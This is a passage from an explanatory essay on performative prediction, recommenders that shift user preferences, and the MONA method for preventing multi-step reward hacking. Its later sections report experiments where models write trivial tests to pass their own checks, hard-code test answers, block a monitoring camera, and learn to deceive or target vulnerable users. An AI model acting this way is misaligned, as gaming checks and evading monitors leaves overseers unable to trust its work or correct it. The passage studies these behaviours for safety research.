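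That average has to be accurate. For an even bet with a chance $p$ of winning, the best stake under log utility is a fraction $2p - 1$ of the gambler's wealth. A gambler who believes $p$ is 60% when it is really 55% stakes 20% instead of 10%, and their growth falls to almost exactly zero. Someone who searches many bets for the best one is especially likely to overestimate $p$, because of the optimizer's curse. Staking less guards against this error and gives up relatively little growth. If the true chance is 60%, staking half the best amount still gives about three quarters of the growth.

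None of these utilities gives a myopic solution in general if the stake affects the odds. A large bet can worsen the gambler's odds in later rounds, and the best stake then depends on its effect on those rounds as well as the current one.

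## When the choice changes the people, the data or the next situation

A model can change the people whose behaviour it predicts, just as a large bet can change later odds. If a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. This is causal Goodhart in which the optimiser's own choice is the intervention, and it happens again each time someone updates the model.

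The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the outcome it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount the answer that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in the 1950s. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes, though it may not be the best one to publish.

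### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data once that model is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a data point $z$. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

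$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

For example, suppose a platform chooses an amount $\theta$ of one kind of video to show, and a user's appetite for such videos is $z$. Engagement is $\theta z$ and the cost of showing the videos is $\theta^2/2$, so the loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. Users acquire a taste for what they see, so their average appetite is $1 + 0.25\theta$.

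A platform that ignores this effect measures the current average appetite and sets $\theta$ equal to it, which minimises the loss on the current data. If it starts from 0 and repeats this, it chooses 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and settles at 4/3. The average appetite there is also 4/3, so retraining changes nothing. The expected loss is about −0.89.

A platform that takes the effect into account minimises

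$$\frac{\theta^2}{2} - \theta(1 + 0.25\theta) = \frac{\theta^2}{4} - \theta,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 2$, with an expected loss of −1. This optimum isn't stable. The average appetite is now 1.5, so retraining would reduce $\theta$ to 1.5. On the data collected so far, that looks like an improvement to −1.125. But once the platform shows fewer videos, appetite falls to 1.375 and the loss is actually −0.94.

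### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under conditions on three quantities:

- *Sensitivity* $\varepsilon$: changing the parameters by a distance $d$ shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon d$. The shift is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
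- *Smoothness* $\beta$: the slope of the loss in $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
- *Strong convexity* $\gamma$: the loss curves upward in $\theta$ at least as much as the parabola $\gamma\theta^2/2$.

Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. To see why, suppose two models differ by $d$. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss curves upward, the models retrained on those data differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. If this is less than $d$, each round brings the model closer to the stable point. In the video example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, so each round cuts the remaining distance to a quarter.

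Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any of these conditions doesn't hold. If appetite were $1 + 1.2\theta$, for instance, the platform would choose 1, then 2.2, then 3.64, and so on without limit. An abrupt response can also prevent convergence. Suppose a traffic service predicts congestion as a number from 0 to 1, with squared error as its loss. Drivers avoid the road completely if the prediction is at least one half, and fill it otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Always predicting one half gives the lowest loss, even though the actual congestion is then always 0.

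The stable and optimal points can't be too far apart if the loss doesn't react strongly to the data. If a change of one unit in the data changes the loss by at most $L_z$, the distance between the two points is at most

$$\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

In the video example, if $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 2, then $L_z$ is 2 and the bound is 1. The actual distance is 2/3.

This bound can be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable point can even have the highest performative risk. Suppose the average appetite is $0.75\theta$, so people want such videos only because they have seen them. Each round of retraining then reduces $\theta$ by a quarter, moving it towards the stable point at 0. But the performative risk is $\theta^2/2 - 0.75\theta^2 = -0.25\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. If $\theta$ could go up to 10, the platform's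 loss would be lowest when it showed 10 units.

Miller and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on how the data shift, the performative risk is convex if $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2\beta)$, and so has no misleading local minimum. This bound is half the threshold for retraining. Between the two thresholds, retraining can converge reliably to a very poor model. Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to the model and then using that estimate to minimise the loss. This can find the optimum, but it also gives the platform a way to exploit its influence.

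### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to lower the performative risk. Let $\phi$ be the model in use now and $\theta$ its replacement, and write $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ for the average loss of $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}$. Then

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \bigl[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\bigr].$$

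*Learning* lowers the first term by fitting people as they are, and *steering* lowers the term in brackets by changing people so that the loss falls.

In the video example, moving from the stable point of 4/3 to the optimum of 2 worsens the first term from −0.89 to −0.67. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.33, to −1. The net improvement therefore comes entirely from making users want more of the videos.

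Whether this is good depends on whether the users wanted to change. Suppose they didn't, and we judge the result by their original average appetite of 1.

| Amount shown | Appetite afterwards | Loss by that appetite | Loss by original appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 4/3 | 1.33 | −0.89 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |

Judged by the original appetite, the stable point is clearly better than the performative optimum, which is no better than showing nothing. So the performative optimum, though wider in scope, can be the worse outcome, because it uses influence that nobody wanted. Counting the effect on the next state corrected a mistake in the left/right example, but it causes one here because the platform's loss counts extra engagement as a gain however it comes about.

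Retraining also raises users' appetite by a third, though it doesn't aim to. But it stops changing users once the model fits them, while an optimiser that anticipates their response keeps changing them as long as doing so improves its objective. *Performative Power* (2022) links the incentive to steer users to a firm's market position, because a firm with more power over people's behaviour has more to gain from steering them.

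It may not be possible to tell from the data what has happened, because at a stable point the model fits the current data as well as any model could. Existing users can also be unrepresentative of everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil a prediction while the wider population does the opposite. It also proves that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

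Live tests of chat models have a similar problem. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can change which tasks its users attempt, for example by suggesting easier follow-up tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If users bring equal numbers of each, it succeeds 70% of the time. If its suggestions raise the share of easy tasks to 80%, its success rate rises to 82%, even though the model is no more capable. Holding the tasks fixed doesn't fully solve this, because users may need time to discover that a new model can do things they had stopped asking for.

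### A short-sighted learner in a longer loop

One way to avoid steering is to use an algorithm that counts only its current loss or reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether such an algorithm stays short-sighted when it is part of a larger training process. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in the data. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance but the algorithm doesn't learn to pursue it.

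They designed two minimal tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction for the current step is 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss but removes the other number's entire variance from the later loss. The learner fails the test if it accepts the higher loss now to reduce the loss later.

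In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward immediately but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Since the discount factor is 0, the agent is supposed to defect, and mostly cooperating counts as a failure.

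Simple learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners' own objective didn't change, but large populations often failed, especially when replacements were frequent.

Krueger and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. The first is that selection after several steps can favour learners whose earlier actions have raised their reward by then. The second explains why failures also occurred when selection took place after every step. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it tends to get a reward of 0, while an established defector gets −0.5. Selecting for the current reward then favours cooperators, even though cooperating lowers the current reward. To check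 the first explanation, they used a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over an interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

Correlation can cause failure without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. With a discount factor of 0 and a random action 10% of the time, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. When the agent switches to defecting, it gets 0.5 once and then −0.5 each time it defects again, so its estimate for defection falls back towards its estimate for cooperation. In those 10 runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the others, they were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, and the agent always defected. The failures required a special start, with cooperation as the first state and an artificial memory of a bad result from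 defecting. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but this result doesn't show that failure is common.

### Swapping the contexts

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperation no longer improves the cooperator's own relative score. There should be more learners than steps between selections, so that selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced.

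In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. With Q-learning, no run cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation. A recommender predicted which of ten kinds of article each of ten types of user would click. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, in 20 trials. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the remaining users were typically all of one type.

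Above about 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below that they caused less, so only fairly capable recommenders seem to have exploited the shift. Context swapping had little effect on the amount of change when the outer loop was used, and mainly slowed learning when it wasn't. Krueger and colleagues suggest that context swapping was unsuitable here because the copies ended up with different users, for whom different recommendations were best. They also built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that the outer loop can increase such a shift, but not how large the shift is on real platforms.

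There seems to be no published replication of these tests. The closest later evidence, which concerns a more direct incentive, is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024). Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Such behaviour could easily be hidden in an average over all users.

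### Recommenders that change what people want

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences gradually move towards whatever they expect to find satisfying. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable and therefore easier to engage. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement on the current step and used reinforcement learning to train another to maximise it over a longer period.

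To judge the results, they also scored the chosen items by the users' initial preferences and by their "natural" preferences, those they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users. The penalised recommenders were trained on the sum of all three scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
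|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement but scored worst when judged by the preferences that people started with or would otherwise have developed. It moved most users to the same narrow range of preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but much less strongly.

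With the penalty, the long-term recommender did best on the sum of the scores, partly because it was trained on that sum. The drop in engagement, about 30%, is more informative.

A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users on records of what they had seen and chosen. Recommenders trained with this user model reached a combined score of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model overestimated the second score as 7.17, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly. These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed so that changing preferences would be rewarded. They also treat exposure to random content as natural, which is debatable.

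### Why a short horizon isn't enough

In this simulation, looking less far ahead reduced unwanted influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether shorter lookahead always does so. The paper extends the Markov decision process so that an action can change both the state and the reward function a person uses to judge it. An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes that person's reward function develop differently than it would if the system did nothing.

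In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy videos to a man named Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them.

| Steps counted | Total from showing the videos |
|---|---|
| 1 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 10 | 800 |

The influence increases the system's total reward only if the system counts at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can change once and never change back. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system with a long enough horizon always has an incentive to cause the change.

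A shorter horizon helps by ruling out influence that takes more steps than the system counts, and by leaving fewer steps for other influence to increase the reward. But it can also leave out the later harm from a choice. Suppose clickbait gets a reward of 3 now but disappoints the user, so every later step gets 1, while good recommendations get 2 every time. A system that counts only the first step chooses clickbait, but one that counts three steps chooses good recommendations, because they total 6 and clickbait totals 5. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

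A short horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. A longer horizon causes the harm in Bob's case but prevents the harm from clickbait. A designer has to know how the influence works to tell which effect a longer horizon will have.

### Whose preferences should count

If a person's preferences change, a designer has to decide which preferences to judge the result by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a problem with each.

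| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Each moment's reward, by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The whole history, by their final preferences | Ignores earlier objections to the change |
| The whole history, by their initial preferences | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Each moment's reward, by the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
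| Current reward, but only with policies that leave the development of preferences unchanged | May leave little for the system to do |
| Only the next reward | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| The whole history, by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to decide which set is correct |
| Only policies that every possible set of preferences rates at least as good as doing nothing | Often permits nothing else |

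Using Bob's final preferences as the objective is especially dangerous, because he will approve of the conspiracy videos once they have changed him. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training language models on people's judgements of finished answers, where a model can get better ratings by flattering or misleading the judge.

Following a person's initial preferences seems safer, since the system can't gain by changing the standard it must meet. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, then under this objective the system should keep him one, and even bring him back if he changes his mind. The system can also have a reason to change someone in a way that makes them unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and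 keeps him one.

The mathematics alone can't settle the question. If the conspiracy videos were instead exercises after an injury, which a patient hates at first and is later glad to have done, the numbers could be the same as Bob's. Yet most people would want the system to encourage the patient. The two cases differ in whether the change is legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers still disagree about which changes of values are legitimate.

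The last rule in the table is meant to avoid this question. It allows influence only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other policy can beat under some of these preferences without doing worse under others. This protects Bob, but it also rules out the exercises if they are a loss under the patient's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues see a choice between being this cautious and judging which influence is acceptable. Caution seems reasonable to me for a recommender, because little is lost if it does nothing. But a system acting as a tutor or therapist is there to change people, so it can't avoid that judgement.

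## Training an optimiser to look only one step ahead

Designers who trust an objective for single choices but not for long plans can try to stop the optimiser from making long plans, but this isn't enough by itself. In the left/right example, a myopic agent goes left because left has the higher rating, and then incurs the penalty of 3. The rating is sufficient for the one-step problem, but the designer cares about the result of both steps. Someone or something else must therefore supply the foresight the optimiser lacks. In the most developed proposal of this kind, an overseer does so by judging how useful each action will be later.

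### Optimising through some channels only

Alignment researchers say an optimiser has *partial agency* when it pursues a goal through some of the channels open to it but not others. For example, when a belief doesn't match the facts, a reasonable person changes the belief, although changing the facts would also produce a match.

Myopia is partial agency over time. Let $f_n(i)$ be the weight that decision $n$ gives to the reward on step $i$. For a fully myopic agent, this weight is 1 when $i = n$ and 0 otherwise. If the weights were the same for every decision, all the decisions would aim to increase the same weighted sum of rewards. Myopic weights differ from one decision to the next, so a myopic agent can reject a change that would raise the reward on almost every step. In the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, a myopic agent defects every time and gets −0.5 per step, although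 constant cooperation would give 0.

In machine learning, a *stop-gradient* produces a similar restriction. Training usually adjusts a model's parameters by following the slope, or gradient, of the loss. A stop-gradient tells the algorithm to treat part of the formula as a constant when it calculates that slope. The video platform from the previous section had a loss of $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$, where the average appetite $z$ was $1 + 0.25\theta$. With $z$ held constant, the slope is

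$$\theta - z = 0.75\theta - 1,$$

which is zero at the stable point of 4/3. If the slope also includes the effect of $\theta$ on $z$, it is $0.5\theta - 1$, which is zero at the performative optimum of 2. Retraining on current data therefore behaves as if there were a stop-gradient on the users.

Supervised learning, in which a model learns to match given answers, tends to optimise only one step ahead by default. Suppose a slightly wrong answer to one question would make the next question much easier. Training would credit the lower loss on the second question to the parameters that produced the second answer, and would only penalise the parameters that produced the first. If the same parameters happen to produce both answers, training can still reinforce this strategy. Reinforcement learning normally passes credit for later rewards back to earlier actions, so it can learn such a strategy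 much more easily.

### Consequences within a single step

A myopic system can still exploit any effect of its output that arrives before its reward. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A bank has a 20% chance of failing if the forecaster predicts that it will survive, but predicting failure would start a run on the bank and raise that chance to 95%. The forecaster would be right 80% of the time if it predicted survival and 95% of the time if it predicted failure, so it predicts failure even if it counts only its immediate reward.

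Some researchers therefore want to go beyond myopia and use an objective that scores only the output itself, not its consequences. For example, the designer could score the forecast by how close it comes to one that a trusted analyst writes down in private. The forecaster would then gain nothing by causing a run.

This kind of objective is hard to define precisely. Any goal about the world can be turned into a score for outputs by calculating the expected result of each output. In the bank example, predicting failure then scores 0.95 and predicting survival scores 0.80, so the problem returns. It therefore matters how someone arrives at the score, even if the score formally depends only on the output.

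### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combines one-step training with a forward-looking reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In *single-step* reward hacking, an agent takes one undesired action that earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a better rating. In *multi-step* reward hacking, an agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward. A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response that it could react to.

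Farquhar and colleagues think the second kind is harder to catch. There are many more sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no human has experience with. An overseer may see every step of such a plan without understanding where it leads.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus everything that it makes possible later:

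$$\max_a \; r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr].$$

MONA replaces the sum over later steps with an approval reward $r^A$:

$$\max_a \; r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if that step looks useful to the overseer.

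In the left/right example, suppose the overseer knows about the penalty. The best total available afterwards is −2 from the left state and 1 from the right. If the overseer uses these totals as approvals, left scores 1 − 2 = −1 and right scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the one-step agent goes right. The overseer doesn't need to know the exact penalty, because any estimate of it above 1 leads to the same choice.

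Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy, the MONA agent is optimal, because it picks the action with the highest $Q^*$. They also prove that if the approval instead reflects the value of an expert's policy $\pi$, the agent picks the action with the highest $Q_\pi$, so in every state it does at least as well as the expert or a perfect imitation of the expert.

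Approximate approval still limits the loss. Suppose the sum of the two rewards is always within $\varepsilon$ of an action's true $Q^*$. As in the bound for lookahead, the agent then loses at most $2\varepsilon$ with each choice, so the total loss over $T$ undiscounted steps is at most $2\varepsilon T$. The errors can still add up, but the agent has no reason to seek out future states where they are large, unless the approval itself rewards actions that lead there.

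### The incentives that remain

Farquhar and colleagues state the argument about incentives precisely using a *causal influence diagram*, whose arrows show which quantities affect others. Under a criterion from earlier work, an agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to a reward it is optimising.

In their diagram, action $a_i$ affects state $s_i$, which affects the rewards on that step and the next state. For ordinary reinforcement learning, there is a path to every later reward:

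$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. MONA training evaluates action $a_i$ using only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. According to Theorem 3.1 in the paper, the MONA agent has an incentive to control $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but no later state or reward.

The action still changes later states, but by the theorem, training doesn't favour the action for those changes. The theorem doesn't rule out manipulation of the overseer, because $r^A_i$ is on the list. An agent can gain by making an action look more useful than it is, provided the gain comes within the same step.

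### Writing one's own tests

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it.

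Both methods used the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning also used the reward for the code to train the choice of tests, while MONA trained each step only on its own reward.

The test rating had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.10 for their rating and the code passes 80% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.09 and the code passes them all. Ignoring the length penalty, the totals are 0.90 and 1.09, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA favours thorough tests because it counts only the ratings, 0.10 and 0.09, when training the test-writing step.

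The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more observed reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on separate high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one problem that asked for a sorted list, every test it wrote used the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted the list.

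In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, AXRP podcast host Filan questioned this experiment because a trivial test can be perfectly correct. If the rater checked only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would get the same score, and training with MONA wouldn't favour the thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the rater probably also favours more comprehensive tests, although it isn't instructed to. The team hadn't run a version with a strict correctness score. Lindner thinks the biased rater is a fair model of a human overseer, who would also find ten identical tests odd.

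A strict correctness score would not be enough even for the first step, because trivial tests would tie for the top score. MONA removed the pressure towards easy tests, and the rater's bias probably added some pressure towards good ones. Both methods had the same rater, so the comparison isolates the effect of passing rewards back. It is weaker evidence that one-step training produces good behaviour when the overseer can't tell good preparation from bad.

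The outcome was similar in a second setting, which used fictional loan applications. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used information they were supposed to ignore, while those trained with MONA didn't.

### The blocked camera

The remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 on every step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, twice the maximum length of an episode, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever it has time to push both boxes in.

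Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the value function of a policy that performs the task as intended. They added different amounts of random noise to represent worse overseers, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised.

With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. In versions of the task where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared. A real designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would find it hard to choose such a horizon in advance.

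The paper is ambiguous about how the agents with longer horizons used approval. Its general formula counts a limited number of immediate rewards and adds approval once at the end, but its description of the experiment adds approval to the reward on every step and then sums over the horizon. The second method would count the same future several times, as in the detour example, and could explain some of the behaviour at intermediate horizons. This repeated counting doesn't affect the one-step agent. It also doesn't explain hacking by an ordinary agent without approval, which hacks because blocking the camera earns more reward.

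Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task, with ten trials per method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data they released. Networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Those trained with MONA hacked in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

An agent trained with MONA might avoid a hack only because it never tries it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced the hack with the intended behaviour, so one-step training can remove an existing multi-step strategy as well as fail to discover one.

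These results support the claim about incentives better than the practical proposal. The best approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which a designer normally won't have. The researchers also chose their settings to bring out multi-step hacking. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to find a way for them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues think problems with the learning set-up were the likely cause.

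### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer that waits to see an action's results before approving it would make fewer mistakes. But waiting can bring back the incentives that one-step training removed, even though the agent still optimises only one step.

In the extreme case, the overseer waits until the end and uses the sum of all later rewards as the approval. MONA's objective is then the same as that of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the causal diagram, arrows lead from the action through the later states and rewards to the current approval, so the agent again has an incentive to control those states and rewards.

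A less obvious case uses a separate policy that no longer learns. After each action by the agent, this frozen policy finishes the task, and its total score becomes the approval for that action. The agent can't coordinate with its own future self, but it can set up a hack for the frozen policy to complete. Suppose the frozen policy in Camera Dropbox pushes boxes into the hole until the episode ends. It will score about 2 if the agent has put its box in front of the camera, and about 1 if the camera is clear. The one-step agent therefore blocks the camera, even though it considers only the approval for its next action.

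Farquhar and colleagues tried this kind of approval in the loan application setting, and multi-step hacking returned. Repeating the procedure could make the hacking worse. If the improved policy replaces the frozen one after each round, the procedure becomes *policy iteration*, a standard method that converges on the best policy for the observed reward, even if that policy relies on hacks.

The overseer's forecast therefore must not depend on what the agent's action actually leads to. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

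| Source of the approval | Limitation or risk |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Misses good actions whose use the overseer can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May foresee the reward from a hack without reporting the hack |
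| Overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Overseer uses the real final reward | Same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. It lets an agent do better than its overseer, because people can often recognise a good action they wouldn't have thought of.

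The prediction market example shows that the source of a forecast matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose traders bet on the score the code will get in the test-writing task. A trader who notices that trivial tests are easy to pass will correctly predict a high score and has no reason to explain why. The overseer then approves of trivial tests because of an accurate forecast that they will score well on the proxy. As in the bank problem, the score formally depends only on the action but has the consequences built in.

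### A learned overseer

Heath also tested approval that comes from a learned model. The work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Heath repackaged the code for Camera Dropbox and confirmed the original contrast from the released data, without repeating the full neural-network training.

Heath's overseer consists of two simple classifiers trained on examples of behaviour. One estimates the probability that an action is part of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it is part of a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, Heath also calibrated the probabilities, adjusting them to match observed frequencies.

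| Approval | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Exact | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Learned and calibrated | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer did neither in about 88% of cases. Its average true return was −0.363, close to the −0.5 an agent receives if it uses all 50 steps without pushing in a box. An agent that can hardly push one box into a hole has little opportunity to push in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges.

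The low success rate isn't strong evidence against learned approval either. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. With more training, the agent might learn the task or rediscover the hack.

To learn the probability of a hack, the classifiers also needed examples that had already been identified as hacks. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases in which the overseer can't identify them. A more relevant test would train the overseer only on judgements about whether actions look useful, and then check whether it accidentally approves the first step of a hack.

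### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacking. In the test-writing task, a model could write good tests and then produce code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. This happened in some runs, and the length penalty on the code was meant to discourage it.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and fix. If each step has ten options, an overseer must understand ten actions for one step but ten billion sequences for ten steps. Lindner adds that a long sequence of actions can gradually lead to situations where people no longer trust their own judgement and rely on the numerical reward instead.

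How much this helps depends on the size of a step. If the model wrote its tests and its code in a single response, the same hack would fit into one step and MONA would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable damage on its own. For a very capable agent, that could mean very short steps. Shorter steps require more judgements and can make it harder to see what each step contributes.

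### Plans the overseer can't foresee

MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. An overseer who approved only of familiar moves would have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

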